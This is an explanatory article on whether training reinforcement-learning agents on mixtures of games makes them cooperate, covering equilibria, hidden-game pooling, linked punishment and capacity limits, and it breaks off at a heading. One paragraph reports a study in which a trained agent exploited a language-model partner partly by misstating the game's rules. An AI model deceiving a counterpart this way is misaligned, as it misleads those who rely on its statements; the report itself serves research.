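# Training agents on many games at once to make them cooperate: theory, experiments and proposed uses

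## Games, equilibria and what it means to train on a mixture

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes the situation, acts and receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, to collect more reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

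Researchers usually train such agents on one game. The agents often settle into behavior that gives them poor results, such as cheating each other, or into a private convention that fails with a new partner. One proposed remedy is to train the same agents on many games at once. Asking whether this makes them more cooperative raises several questions with different answers, and distinguishing these questions takes a little game theory.

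*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts games by how the players' rewards relate. In a shared-reward game, all players receive the same reward, so their only problem is to act well together. In a competitive game, one player's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, each player has its own reward, and the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

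### Three small games

The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
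| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets one more point by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). So two players who each maximize their own payoff both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

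The Stag Hunt looks similar and behaves differently.

| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a player whose partner cooperates does best to cooperate too, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, since a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. With these numbers, cooperating has the higher expected payoff exactly when the partner's probability of cooperating is above one half. In Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues' terms, players defect in the Stag Hunt only out of fear that their partner will, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma they defect out of both fear and greed.

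Repetition changes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the same two players meet again and again with no known last round, and γ is 0.9. A player can now make its moves depend on what happened before. One such strategy, grim trigger, cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for ever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), John Nash had already noted in the early 1950s that grim trigger is an equilibrium strategy when the game repeats indefinitely. Adding up the discounted payoffs gives this table:

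| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, γ = 0.9 | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 30, 30 | 9, 13 |
| **Always defect** | 13, 9 | 10, 10 |

A player who always defects against grim trigger earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 13, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. If players can choose only between these two strategies, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has the structure of a Stag Hunt, with a good equilibrium where both play grim trigger and a bad one where both always defect.

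The full game has many more strategies. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) considers players who remember only the last round and learn by playing copies of themselves. These learners can settle on three strategies: always defect, grim trigger, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. They can settle on Pavlov only if γ exceeds the gain from one defection divided by the loss from the round of punishment that follows. With the payoffs above, that threshold is (4 − 3)/(3 − 1), or one half.

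### Why independent learners tend to defect

When a game has several equilibria, the problem of which one the learners end up in is called equilibrium selection. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, name it as one of two main difficulties when agents learn separately. The other is that each agent's partners change their behavior while it learns. The simplest learners ignore this and treat the other players as part of a fixed environment.

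In the last table, grim trigger does better than constant defection even when the chance of meeting another grim-trigger player is only slightly above 1 in 18. That comparison is between two finished strategies, whereas learners start by acting more or less at random. A partner who acts at random neither rewards cooperation nor punishes defection, so defecting earns a higher payoff in every round. Bertrand and colleagues note that when both players move at random, always defect is the only strategy on which learning can settle. Both agents therefore stop cooperating before either can learn to reciprocate.

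Agents need memory of earlier rounds to reciprocate cooperation, but memory does not remove the equilibrium in which everyone defects. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, showed this in an experiment that should have favoured cooperation. Their agents could remember the last round, began as if both had just cooperated, and faced only a 5 per cent chance after each round that the game would end. The agents learned to cooperate reliably only when the reward for defecting was so low that the game was no longer a dilemma.

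However, only some learning methods tend towards defection. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much future reward each action should bring, can escape mutual defection if the table's starting entries are optimistic enough. Repeated defection lowers the estimate for defecting to its true value, which is 10 in the example above. That is below the still untested estimate for cooperating, and since both players use the same table, they switch together and end up playing Pavlov. In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) build learning rules that favour the equilibria with the highest total reward. So besides training on a mixture of games, one can try to move learners out of a bad equilibrium by changing the learning rule, the starting point or the partners.

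### Many games or many partners

A mixture of games is a set of games with a probability for each. Before every training episode the computer draws one game, m, from this distribution, M. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, write the aim of such training as finding the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ S(π, π, m) ], with m drawn from M,

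where S is the total reward when the two listed policies play game m together and E is the average. The policy appears twice because the agent plays against a copy of itself, which is called self-play. The more common approach keeps the game fixed and varies the partner:

J(π) = E[ S(π′, π, m) ], with π′ drawn from a population P and m fixed.

The first formula gives the agent game diversity, and the second gives it partner diversity. Jha and colleagues' games all have the same rules and shared reward, and differ only in starting positions. A broader mixture could also vary the payoffs. Mixed-motive games have no single score to maximise, so each agent maximises its own reward, averaged over M.

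Training against varied partners can change the behavior learners settle into, even when the game stays the same. Weis and colleagues trained agents only on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a simple player with a randomly chosen strategy, and it had to work out from the moves which kind it faced. These agents learned to cooperate. When the researchers removed the simple players, or told agents at the start which kind of partner they faced, the agents ended up in mutual defection.

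In their explanation, an agent that adapts to its partner within an episode can be extorted, meaning that the partner can steer it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents both adapt and both try to extort each other, each is pushed towards cooperation. This matters for any experiment with many games, because new games also change how the partners behave. If cooperation rises, the variety of partners may have caused it.

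### Three claims about what a mixture does

"Training on many games makes agents cooperate" can mean at least three things.

The claim that training on many games makes agents cooperate can be a claim about equilibrium selection. The Stag Hunt has a good and a bad equilibrium, and training on other games removes neither. On this reading, it only makes learners more likely to reach the good one, perhaps because they start out expecting their partners to cooperate. Once they reach it, no learner can gain by changing strategy alone.

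A claim about a mixture can also be a claim about a new game, because drawing m at random and then playing it is itself one large game. A strategy in the large game is a plan for every m. Suppose the draw gives the Prisoner's Dilemma above with probability 0.4 and the Stag Hunt with probability 0.6, and the players cannot tell which they are in. Against a cooperator, cooperating has an average payoff of 3.6 and defecting 3.4. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the large game, although it is not an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma alone. The effect disappears if the players can see which game they are in and nothing else links the games.

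The claim can also be about habit. The agent can tell that it is in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma but cooperates anyway, because cooperating raised its score in most of the games it trained on. It gives up a point each time, and no equilibrium of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the larger game formed by the mixture supports this behavior. More training on the Prisoner's Dilemma should gradually eliminate the habit.

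All three can look like the same cooperating agent in a single test episode, but they should respond differently to two checks. Telling the agent which game it is in should end cooperation that depends on not knowing, but should not change a well-selected equilibrium. Further training on that game alone should remove a habit, but it should also remove cooperation that only the large game supported, so a researcher needs both checks.

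### Skill and willingness

An agent can fail to cooperate because it does not know how, or because it gets a higher reward by defecting. Two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping the same way have the first problem. Both are willing to give way, but they have no convention for which side to take. Shared-reward games contain only this problem, since no player can gain by letting a partner down. Doing well with strangers in such a game shows that an agent can coordinate, but not what it would do if it could gain by cheating. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains only the second problem, because the cooperative move is obvious but the agent must forgo the extra point it could get by defecting. Many real situations pose both problems, as Lerer and Peysakhovich point out, because players who could gain by defecting must also settle which way to cooperate and how to split the gains.

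Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, similarly distinguish how willing agents are to cooperate from whether they have the means, such as a way to communicate, a reputation to protect or a partner similar enough to predict. They add that an agent may be willing to cooperate with its copy because it values the group or because the two happen to share a goal. We should expect it to keep cooperating once their rewards conflict only in the first case. One of their proposed tests varies whether the partner will learn what the agent chose. If the agent cooperates less when the partner will not find out, and nothing else about the partner has changed, then it was cooperating partly because it expected the partner to reciprocate.

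In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) list understanding others, communication, commitment and institutions among the capabilities that cooperation needs, and warn that these capabilities can also be used to exclude or coerce people. Sellers who coordinate to fix prices, for example, harm their customers.

### What a convincing test needs

Testing the agents requires a held-out game, one they never met in training. Training on a few variants is also not enough. *Certifying cooperation* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports results from CoinRun, a single-player platform game with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did clearly worse on new levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still visible at 16,000. How different the held-out game should be depends on the claim, since a new kitchen layout tests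 something much narrower than a new set of payoffs.

The partners must be unfamiliar too. Agents in self-play often learn to rely on a response that only their training partners give, which *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) calls an "arbitrary handshake". Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame failures with new partners partly on free-riding, where one agent learns to let the other do the work, in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. The usual check is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

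Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, tests agents on a large scale with partners they did not meet in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite and found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped worse with new social situations than agents trained on their own reward. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with over 50 games and over 250 test scenarios. This version can also record how the other players fare, which would expose agents that cooperate among themselves at everyone else's expense. But agents may practise each game without limit before the test, so a good score is not evidence of how they would do in games held out from training.

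A control group trained on one game, with the same amount of training and the same variety of partners, is needed to tell whether the mixture of games caused the cooperation. Without this control, the cooperation could be due to longer training or to the variety of partners, an effect that Weis and colleagues found.

The agent also needs to be tested with a partner who defects. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models to divide coins that were worth more to one player than to the other. Models rewarded for the joint total earned 49.9 each per round among themselves, close to the maximum, but only 17.5 against greedy models, which earned 50.6. Models trained with a method that accounts for the partner's learning earned less among themselves, 41.6, but earned 26.2 against greedy models and held them to 30.0.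 Testing the models only among themselves would have ranked the ones that were easiest to exploit highest.

The last check is whether the behaviour survives further training. Piche and colleagues found that the language models they tested on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at first got better results than greedy play would, but drifted to greedy play under ordinary reinforcement learning. Even if a finished agent is not trained again, its partners may still be learning, so the researchers also froze an agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort, in part by misstating the rule that decided who valued the coins more. Against the models that punished greed, the new agent did best by cooperating, and it learned to do so.

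## When a mixture changes the equilibrium: information and incentives

Mixing games does not by itself change what agents settle on. Suppose they can always tell which game they are in, have enough capacity to learn a separate rule for each game, and meet partners whose behaviour in one game does not depend on what happened in another. What agent i maximises is then a sum with one term per game:

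J_i = Σ_m M(m) · V_i(π_i,m , π_j,m)

The agent's expected reward in the mixture is the sum over games of M(m) V_i(π_i,m, π_j,m), where M(m) is the probability of game m, π_i,m and π_j,m are the agent's and its partner's rules for that game, and V_i is the agent's expected reward when those rules are played. Each rule appears in only one term, so if the agent could gain by changing its rule for one game, it could make that change without affecting the other terms and raise the sum. If it cannot gain in any single game, it cannot gain by changing several rules at once, because the total change is the sum of the separate changes. A set of strategies is therefore an equilibrium of the mixture exactly when it is an equilibrium in each game.

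If agents can recognise which game they are playing, the probability of each game does not affect the equilibria. Multiplying all of a game's payoffs by the same positive probability does not change which is larger, so a Prisoner's Dilemma that makes up 1 per cent of the mixture still has mutual defection as its only equilibrium. The agents get less practice at it, so they may take longer to learn to defect. Mixing games can also increase the number of bad equilibria. A mixture of ten recognisable Stag Hunts has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equilibria in which the players make a definite choice in each game, including one where everybody defects in all ten.

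Equilibrium selection can separate by game in the same way. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, when agents apply a simple learning rule in every state of a larger game, the long-run outcome has the same selection properties as the rule has in a single small game. If the state is only the name of the game drawn, the agents reach the same equilibrium in each game as they would have reached by training on that game alone.

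A mixture therefore matters only if one of the conditions fails. Agents may have too little capacity to use a separate rule for each game. But a mixture can also affect agents with ample capacity if they lack information about the game, meet the same partner in several games, or bring habits from one game into another.

### Games the agents cannot tell apart

An agent can have a separate rule for each game only if something it observes differs between them. Otherwise it has to play them all by one rule, as in the earlier mixture of a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt, and the outcome can depend on the proportions of the games. The table gives one player's payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma and in a second game, here called the helpful game, in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. The last column averages the payoffs from the two games, assuming they are equally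 likely.

| Own move, partner's move | Prisoner's Dilemma | Helpful game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Let q be the probability of the helpful game. Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating earns 4 + 2q on average and defecting earns 6 − 3q, so cooperating is at least as good once q reaches 0.4. Against a partner who defects, cooperating earns −2 + 5q on average and defecting earns 2 − 2q, so cooperating is better only when q is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Defection therefore dominates below 0.4, meaning that it earns more whatever the partner does, and cooperation dominates above 4/7. Between the two values, the pooled game is a Stag Hunt, as the last column shows for q = 0.5, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria.

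Two players who always cooperate at q = 0.5 average 5 each. If both learn to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma, they will defect in it and keep cooperating in the helpful game. Each then gets 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 6 in the helpful game, an average of 4. The extra information leaves both players worse off because, before they had it, defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma also meant defecting in the helpful game, where defecting lowers their own payoff.

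The result is worse still if only one player can tell the games apart. That player defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates in the helpful game, and at first averages 6. The other player, who has to use one rule for both games, averages 2 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting, so it switches to defection. Both players then average 2.5, half of what they averaged when neither could tell the games apart.

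Even a weak signal about the game can end unconditional cooperation. Suppose each agent sees a private signal of which game it is in, and the signal is correct with probability a. At q = 0.5, an agent whose signal points to the Prisoner's Dilemma should put the chance of the helpful game at 1 − a. If that chance is below 0.4, the agent does better to defect, even if its partner always cooperates. Unconditional cooperation therefore ends once the signal is right more than 60 per cent of the time. With a more favourable mixture, q = 0.9, this threshold rises to about 93 per cent.

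Such signals, including the rewards themselves, are hard to keep out of training. Two agents that cooperate in the first round receive 4 or 6 depending on the game, so an agent with memory then knows which game it is playing. Pooling can last through a longer episode only if the agent does not see its rewards, forgets them, or never learns to use them.

Pooling can also destroy cooperation. At q = 0.3, defection dominates in the pooled game, so the agents defect in the helpful game too and get 0 there when they could have had 6. They average 1.4, while agents that could tell the games apart would average 3.2. Whether hiding the game from agents makes them more cooperative depends on which games are in the mixture and how often each comes up.

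### Not knowing whether the game will repeat

Agents can also be unsure how long a game will last. Suppose a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b, with b larger than c. With probability 1 − p, the players meet for a single round. With probability p, they play a repeated game that continues after each round with probability d and so lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average. Neither player knows which game they are in.

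If both play grim trigger, each earns b − c in every round. A player who defects from the start against grim trigger gets b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when

(1 − p)(b − c) + p(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b

which rearranges to p ≥ c(1 − d)/[d(b − c)]. With b = 4, c = 1 and d = 0.8, the left side is 3(1 − p) + 15p, and the condition is p ≥ 1/12. Mutual cooperation can thus be an equilibrium even if eleven out of twelve games are one-shot dilemmas, provided nobody can tell in advance which ones they are.

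Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. With these numbers, grim trigger has a higher expected payoff than defecting if the partner's chance of playing it is above 1/(12p). This threshold falls from 1 at p = 1/12, where the player would have to be certain of the partner, to 1/2 at p = 1/6 and 1/6 at p = 1/2. More repeated games in the mixture therefore make cooperation easier to reach, as well as making it possible.

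In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated evolution under this kind of uncertainty to explain why people often give money to strangers in anonymous experiments that they will never repeat. In each generation, 500 agents formed random pairs, played either a one-shot or a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Before playing, each agent saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated games, and correctly calculated the probability that its own game was one-shot. Agents that cooperated played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Evolution set the probability that an agent would cooperate when it judged its game more likely to be one-shot than repeated. This probability started near zero and evolved for 10,000 generations.

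When half of all games were one-shot, b was 3 and c was 1, agents that judged their game to be one-shot were wrong 16 per cent of the time. Yet they evolved to cooperate 87 per cent of the time when repeated games averaged five rounds, and 96 per cent when they averaged ten. With a clearer signal, they were wrong 7 per cent of the time and still cooperated 47 per cent of the time when repeated games averaged ten rounds.

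The inequality above explains these results if p is the chance of repetition after the agent has seen its signal. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating with a cooperator is worthwhile when that chance is at least 12.5 per cent for five-round games and about 5.6 per cent for ten-round games. The agents' 16 and 7 per cent both exceed these thresholds. Delton and colleagues call this cooperation irrational, in quotation marks, but Zimmermann and Efferson conclude that the evolved behaviour fits an unbiased rational benchmark, and the calculation supports their conclusion. An agent that defects whenever its game is probably one-shot ignores how much more a repeated game is worth. The intermediate figure of 47 per cent presumably reflects weak selection close to the threshold and need not be an optimal compromise. In the simple analytic model that Delton and colleagues add, the best response is either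 always to cooperate or never to cooperate.

In a second set of simulations, the agents always acted on their beliefs, and evolution set how much evidence they needed before believing that a game would repeat. They evolved to believe this on very little evidence. In typical runs they cooperated in about 60 per cent of one-shot games and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. Delton and colleagues reran both sets of simulations with a 5 per cent chance that an agent would defect by mistake and with grim trigger in place of tit-for-tat, so that one mistake ended cooperation for good. One-shot cooperation fell somewhat but still evolved.

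The main objection to these simulations is that agents could only play tit-for-tat or always defect, whereas a real player might defect first and make up for it later. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, accepted that adding such players would weaken selection for one-shot cooperation, but argued that this would not reverse it.

*Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation* (Zefferman, 2013) then tested this by rebuilding the model with other strategies. One of them defects in the first round and cooperates in every later round. Against tit-for-tat, it saves c in the first round but loses b in the second, if there is one, because the partner defects in return. Steady cooperation does better only if p·d·b is greater than c. With b = 4, c = 1 and d = 0.8, p must exceed 5/16, compared with 1/12 before. When players had no signal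 of the game's length, Zefferman found first-round cooperation stable against this strategy in 160 of 250 parameter settings.

Zefferman's third version included tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and a hesitant strategy, which defects in the first round, cooperates in the second and from then on punishes any defection for ever. Tit-for-two-tats does not punish a single opening defection. With these strategies included, first-round cooperation was stable in none of the 250 settings, and it nearly vanished in the simulations even when the signals pointed strongly to a repeated game. Two players of the hesitant strategy still cooperate in every round after the first, but they defect in a one-shot game because it has only one round.

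Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, replied that their model predicts this. If defecting is the best opening move even in a game that is certain to be long, a player loses nothing by mistaking a long game for a short one and has no reason to cooperate in either. They had assumed that long games favour cooperation and asked only what effect uncertainty about a game's length would add.

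That reply seems right, but uncertainty about length only makes agents open one-shot games the way they open long ones. Whether they open long ones well depends on which strategies are available. In the simulations of *Super-additive cooperation*, a minimal degree of flexibility was enough for repeated interaction to produce low first transfers followed by still lower ones, just as one-shot interaction did. Someone who hopes to improve behaviour in one-shot dilemmas by mixing in repeated games should therefore first check how the agents open the repeated games. The agents must also be unable to recognise a one-shot game in advance. If they could see how many rounds remained, they would defect whenever there was only one.

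### When finding out costs something

Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, modelled agents that can give up some of their payoff to find out which game they are in. An agent either acts on intuition, making the same choice in every game, or deliberates, learning whether the game is one-shot or has future consequences. The payoff lost by deliberating varies at random between encounters, and evolution sets both the agent's choices and the largest loss it will accept to deliberate.

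Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, analyze a simplified version in which both players get nothing from a repeated game if only one of them cooperates. Intuitive cooperation then loses c in the one-shot games and gains b − c in the repeated ones, so among cooperators it does better than defecting when p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c/b. Two strategies can be equilibria. One always defects and never deliberates. The other cooperates by default, but deliberates when doing so reduces its payoff by no more than c(1 − p), and defects if it discovers that the game is one-shot. The threshold is c(1 − p) because deliberating saves the agent c in the fraction 1 − p of its games that are one-shot.

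With b = 4, c = 1 and the payoff lost by deliberating spread evenly between 0 and 1, selection favours the second strategy once p passes about 0.3. At p = 0.5 the agent deliberates half the time, so it cooperates in half of its one-shot dilemmas, although it could have identified all of them. That share would fall if deliberating reduced the agent's payoff by less, and if deliberating had no effect on payoff, the agent would again treat each game separately.

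Mistakes in deliberation make agents even more cooperative, because the mistake that loses them the most is defecting in a repeated game. If deliberation is right 90 per cent of the time and the other numbers stay the same, their formula implies that the agent should stop deliberating and cooperate in every game once p reaches 0.75. Bear and colleagues also let intuition receive some information about the game without deliberating. When repeated games are common enough, selection favours agents that ignore this information and always cooperate.

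*Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) extends the idea from evolution to reinforcement learning. Its agents play with their neighbours in a network and become more likely to repeat whatever has worked best for them, both in how they decide and in what they do. As repeated interaction becomes more likely, the favoured behaviour again shifts from always defecting to cooperating by default.

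The direction of the effect is less certain than these results suggest. In Bear and Rand's model, selection never favours agents that use deliberation to overrule an impulse to defect. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) attributes this to the distribution of costs that Bear and Rand assumed. The paper therefore does not settle whether more deliberation would make a given population more or less cooperative.

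### The same partner in several games

So far, nothing that happened in one game could affect another. But if the same two players meet in several games and remember what happened, each can punish a defection in one game by defecting in all of them. B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed this in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990) for firms that compete in several markets and would all like to keep prices high.

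In a single repeated game, cooperation holds if the one-time gain from defecting is no larger than the discounted value of the later cooperation it forfeits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening tables, with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. In a harder version, where defecting against a cooperator gives 5 instead of 4, the gain is 2. If the other player responds by defecting forever, the first defector loses 2 in every later round of either game. With discount factor γ, that loss is worth 2γ/(1 − γ) today. Played separately, the easy game therefore sustains cooperation if γ is at least 1/3, and the hard game if γ is at least 1/2.

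Now suppose the pair plays both games in every round, and a defection in either ends cooperation in both. A player who defects should then defect in both games at once, for a gain of 3 against a loss of 4γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation therefore holds in both if γ is at least 3/7. When γ is between 3/7 and 1/2, the hard game could not sustain cooperation alone, but the threat of also losing cooperation in the easy game deters the players from defecting.

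Linking two identical games adds nothing, because the gain from defecting and the loss from punishment both double, which leaves the condition for cooperation unchanged. Bernheim and Whinston proved a version of this for identical firms in identical markets with constant returns to scale, where the cost per unit does not depend on how many units a firm makes. Contact in several markets helps firms cooperate when the threat of punishment is stronger than needed in some markets and too weak in others. It can also help when each firm has the advantage in a different market, since each can then hold back where the other is stronger.

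Linked punishment can reduce cooperation. At γ = 0.4, the easy game sustains cooperation by itself, but the two games linked together do not. Players who respond to any defection by ending cooperation in both games would therefore lose the cooperation they could have had in the easy one. Rational players would keep the games separate, but trained agents may not learn to do so.

The result changes when agents play the games one at a time, as they usually do in multi-agent training. Suppose that in each round the computer picks the easy or the hard game with equal probability, and the same two agents keep playing each other. A defector can then exploit only the current game, but the punishment still covers both. The table gives the lowest γ at which the pair can cooperate in both games.

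| | Separate punishment | Linked punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Both games every round | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| One game drawn each round | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Here linking helps even if the two games are identical. With two copies of the easy game drawn at random, linked punishment needs γ to be at least 1/3, while separate punishment needs at least 1/2. Separate punishment needs a higher γ because each copy comes up only half the time, so an agent that defects in one copy has half as much to lose.

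None of this can happen under the most common training scheme, in which each episode contains one game and agents remember nothing from earlier episodes. To use this effect, a designer would have to put several games into one episode, keep the partners together and let them recognise each other. Economists have tested the prediction on people in the laboratory. The logic applies only if the linked games are played with the same partner. If an agent responds to one partner's defection by defecting against somebody else, it has linked its games, but the defector faces no greater threat. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, found that when one game spills over into another, reciprocity is harder to maintain and players need to be more forgiving.

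### Starting points

Experience of other games can also change the strategies learners start with, and so which equilibrium they reach. Suppose that in a Stag Hunt, hunting stag yields a payoff of 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare yields 3 regardless. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it with probability above 3/4. Two learners that start by choosing each option with probability 1/2 will therefore drift towards hare.

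If earlier games have taught both learners to hunt stag 80 per cent of the time, stag yields each of them 3.2 on average, against 3 for hare. Both then hunt stag more often, which increases its advantage, and they settle on the better equilibrium without further help from the other games. If the earlier games had raised the chance only to 70 per cent, stag would yield 2.8, and the learners would end up where random beginners do. An experiment that measures only the average carry-over could easily miss that a carry-over of 20 percentage points has no lasting effect here, while one of 30 points changes the outcome permanently.

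The threshold is much lower in some other games. In the uncertain repeated game above, with p = 1/2, it is enough for a partner to play grim trigger one time in six. Carry-over too weak to change agents' behavior in this Stag Hunt might be sufficient there.

The learners also have to keep their good start while they explore. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied a smooth form of Q-learning in which each agent shifts towards actions with payoffs above its average but is also pulled back towards trying every action. They proved that a phase of exploration can raise or lower the eventual payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game and the starting point. The outcome depends on the whole history of exploration, not just its final level.

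Under their equations, two identical learners in the Stag Hunt above lose the equilibrium near stag once the exploration rate exceeds about 0.28. This rate sets the strength of that pull relative to the pull of payoffs. If exploration stays above that level for long enough, the agents move to the equilibrium near hare and stay there even after exploration returns to zero. An engineer who raises exploration at the start of a new game, as is common, could therefore erase the carry-over that the earlier games were meant to provide.

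Small mistakes can do the same over a longer time. Zhang and colleagues consider, among other rules, log-linear learning, in which agents take turns revising their choice and usually pick the action with the higher payoff. Suppose mistakes are rare enough that an action whose payoff is higher by 1 is ten times as likely to be chosen. In the very long run, the pair then spends a hundred times as long with both hunting hare as with both hunting stag, wherever it began. This may take far longer than any training budget allows, so a good start can still help.

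In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening tables, an agent that starts out cooperating more takes longer to learn to defect, but it still learns to. In the smooth learning model without exploration and with a learning speed of 1, the odds of cooperating shrink by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, because the payoff from defecting is always 1 higher. An agent that starts by cooperating half the time cooperates only 1 per cent of the time after 4.6 units. An agent that learned in other games to cooperate 99 per cent of the time takes 9.2 units to reach the same level. If training stops before then, the agent keeps some of its habit of cooperating.

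## When a mixture changes the equilibrium: limited capacity and coarse categories

An agent can recognise every game it plays and still lack the memory to store a separate rule for each. Bednar and Page (2005), in *Can Game(s) Theory Explain Culture?*, modelled such agents to explain why communities that face the same problem often settle on different behaviour. Their agents have enough memory to play any one of the games well, but not always enough to play two of them well.

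### One machine for several games

Each agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the agent's move, and that state and the partner's move together determine the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states. The machine goes to its cooperating state whenever the partner cooperates and to its defecting state whenever the partner defects. Grim trigger also needs two states, but the machine never leaves its defecting state once it enters it.

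An agent has one set of states for all its games and can choose only which state to start in for each game. Grim trigger's machine always defects if it starts in the defecting state, so a two-state agent can play grim trigger in one game and constant defection in another. It cannot combine grim trigger with tit-for-tat, because the two strategies need different defecting states.

Bednar and Page imagine two fishing communities. In both, a man and a woman share a boat, and each chooses to fish for either coho, large fish that take two people to land, or skimmers, which one person can catch alone. Fishing for coho is the cooperative move, and the payoffs are the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma that was mixed with the helpful game above. The first community also harvests fruit, and the second picks cherries and berries. The man's payoff is listed first.

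| Man's move, woman's move | Fishing (both communities) | Harvesting (first only) | Picking (second only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2, 6 | −2, 10 | 0, 4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 6, −2 | 10, −2 | 6, 2 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |

In the harvesting game, the pair does best by taking turns, which gives each an average of 4. A tit-for-tat machine can play both of this community's games well. In the fishing game, both partners start by cooperating and keep cooperating. In the harvesting game, one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, and since each then copies the other's last move, they swap roles every round. In Bednar and Page's simulations, agents playing these two games evolved tit-for-tat whenever they learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

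In the picking game, the man does better by defecting no matter what the woman does. When he defects, she gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so she needs a cooperating state that she stays in while he defects. To protect cooperation in the fishing game, she needs a cooperating state that she leaves when he defects, and a defecting state to go to. Doing both would take three states, but she has only two.

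She could use both states for grim trigger and do badly at picking. Against a man who also plays grim trigger when fishing, she would then average 4 from fishing and 0 from picking. But if she dropped the threat and cooperated unconditionally when fishing, she would still get 4 there, because he would have no reason to punish her, and she would get 2 from picking. Once she drops the threat, he can defect in the fishing game without being punished, she does better to defect there too, and both end up with 2 from fishing instead of 4. In Bednar and Page's simulations, everyone cooperated in 90 per cent of runs when the agents played only the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the agents defected when they played the picking game as well.

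### Which games fit together

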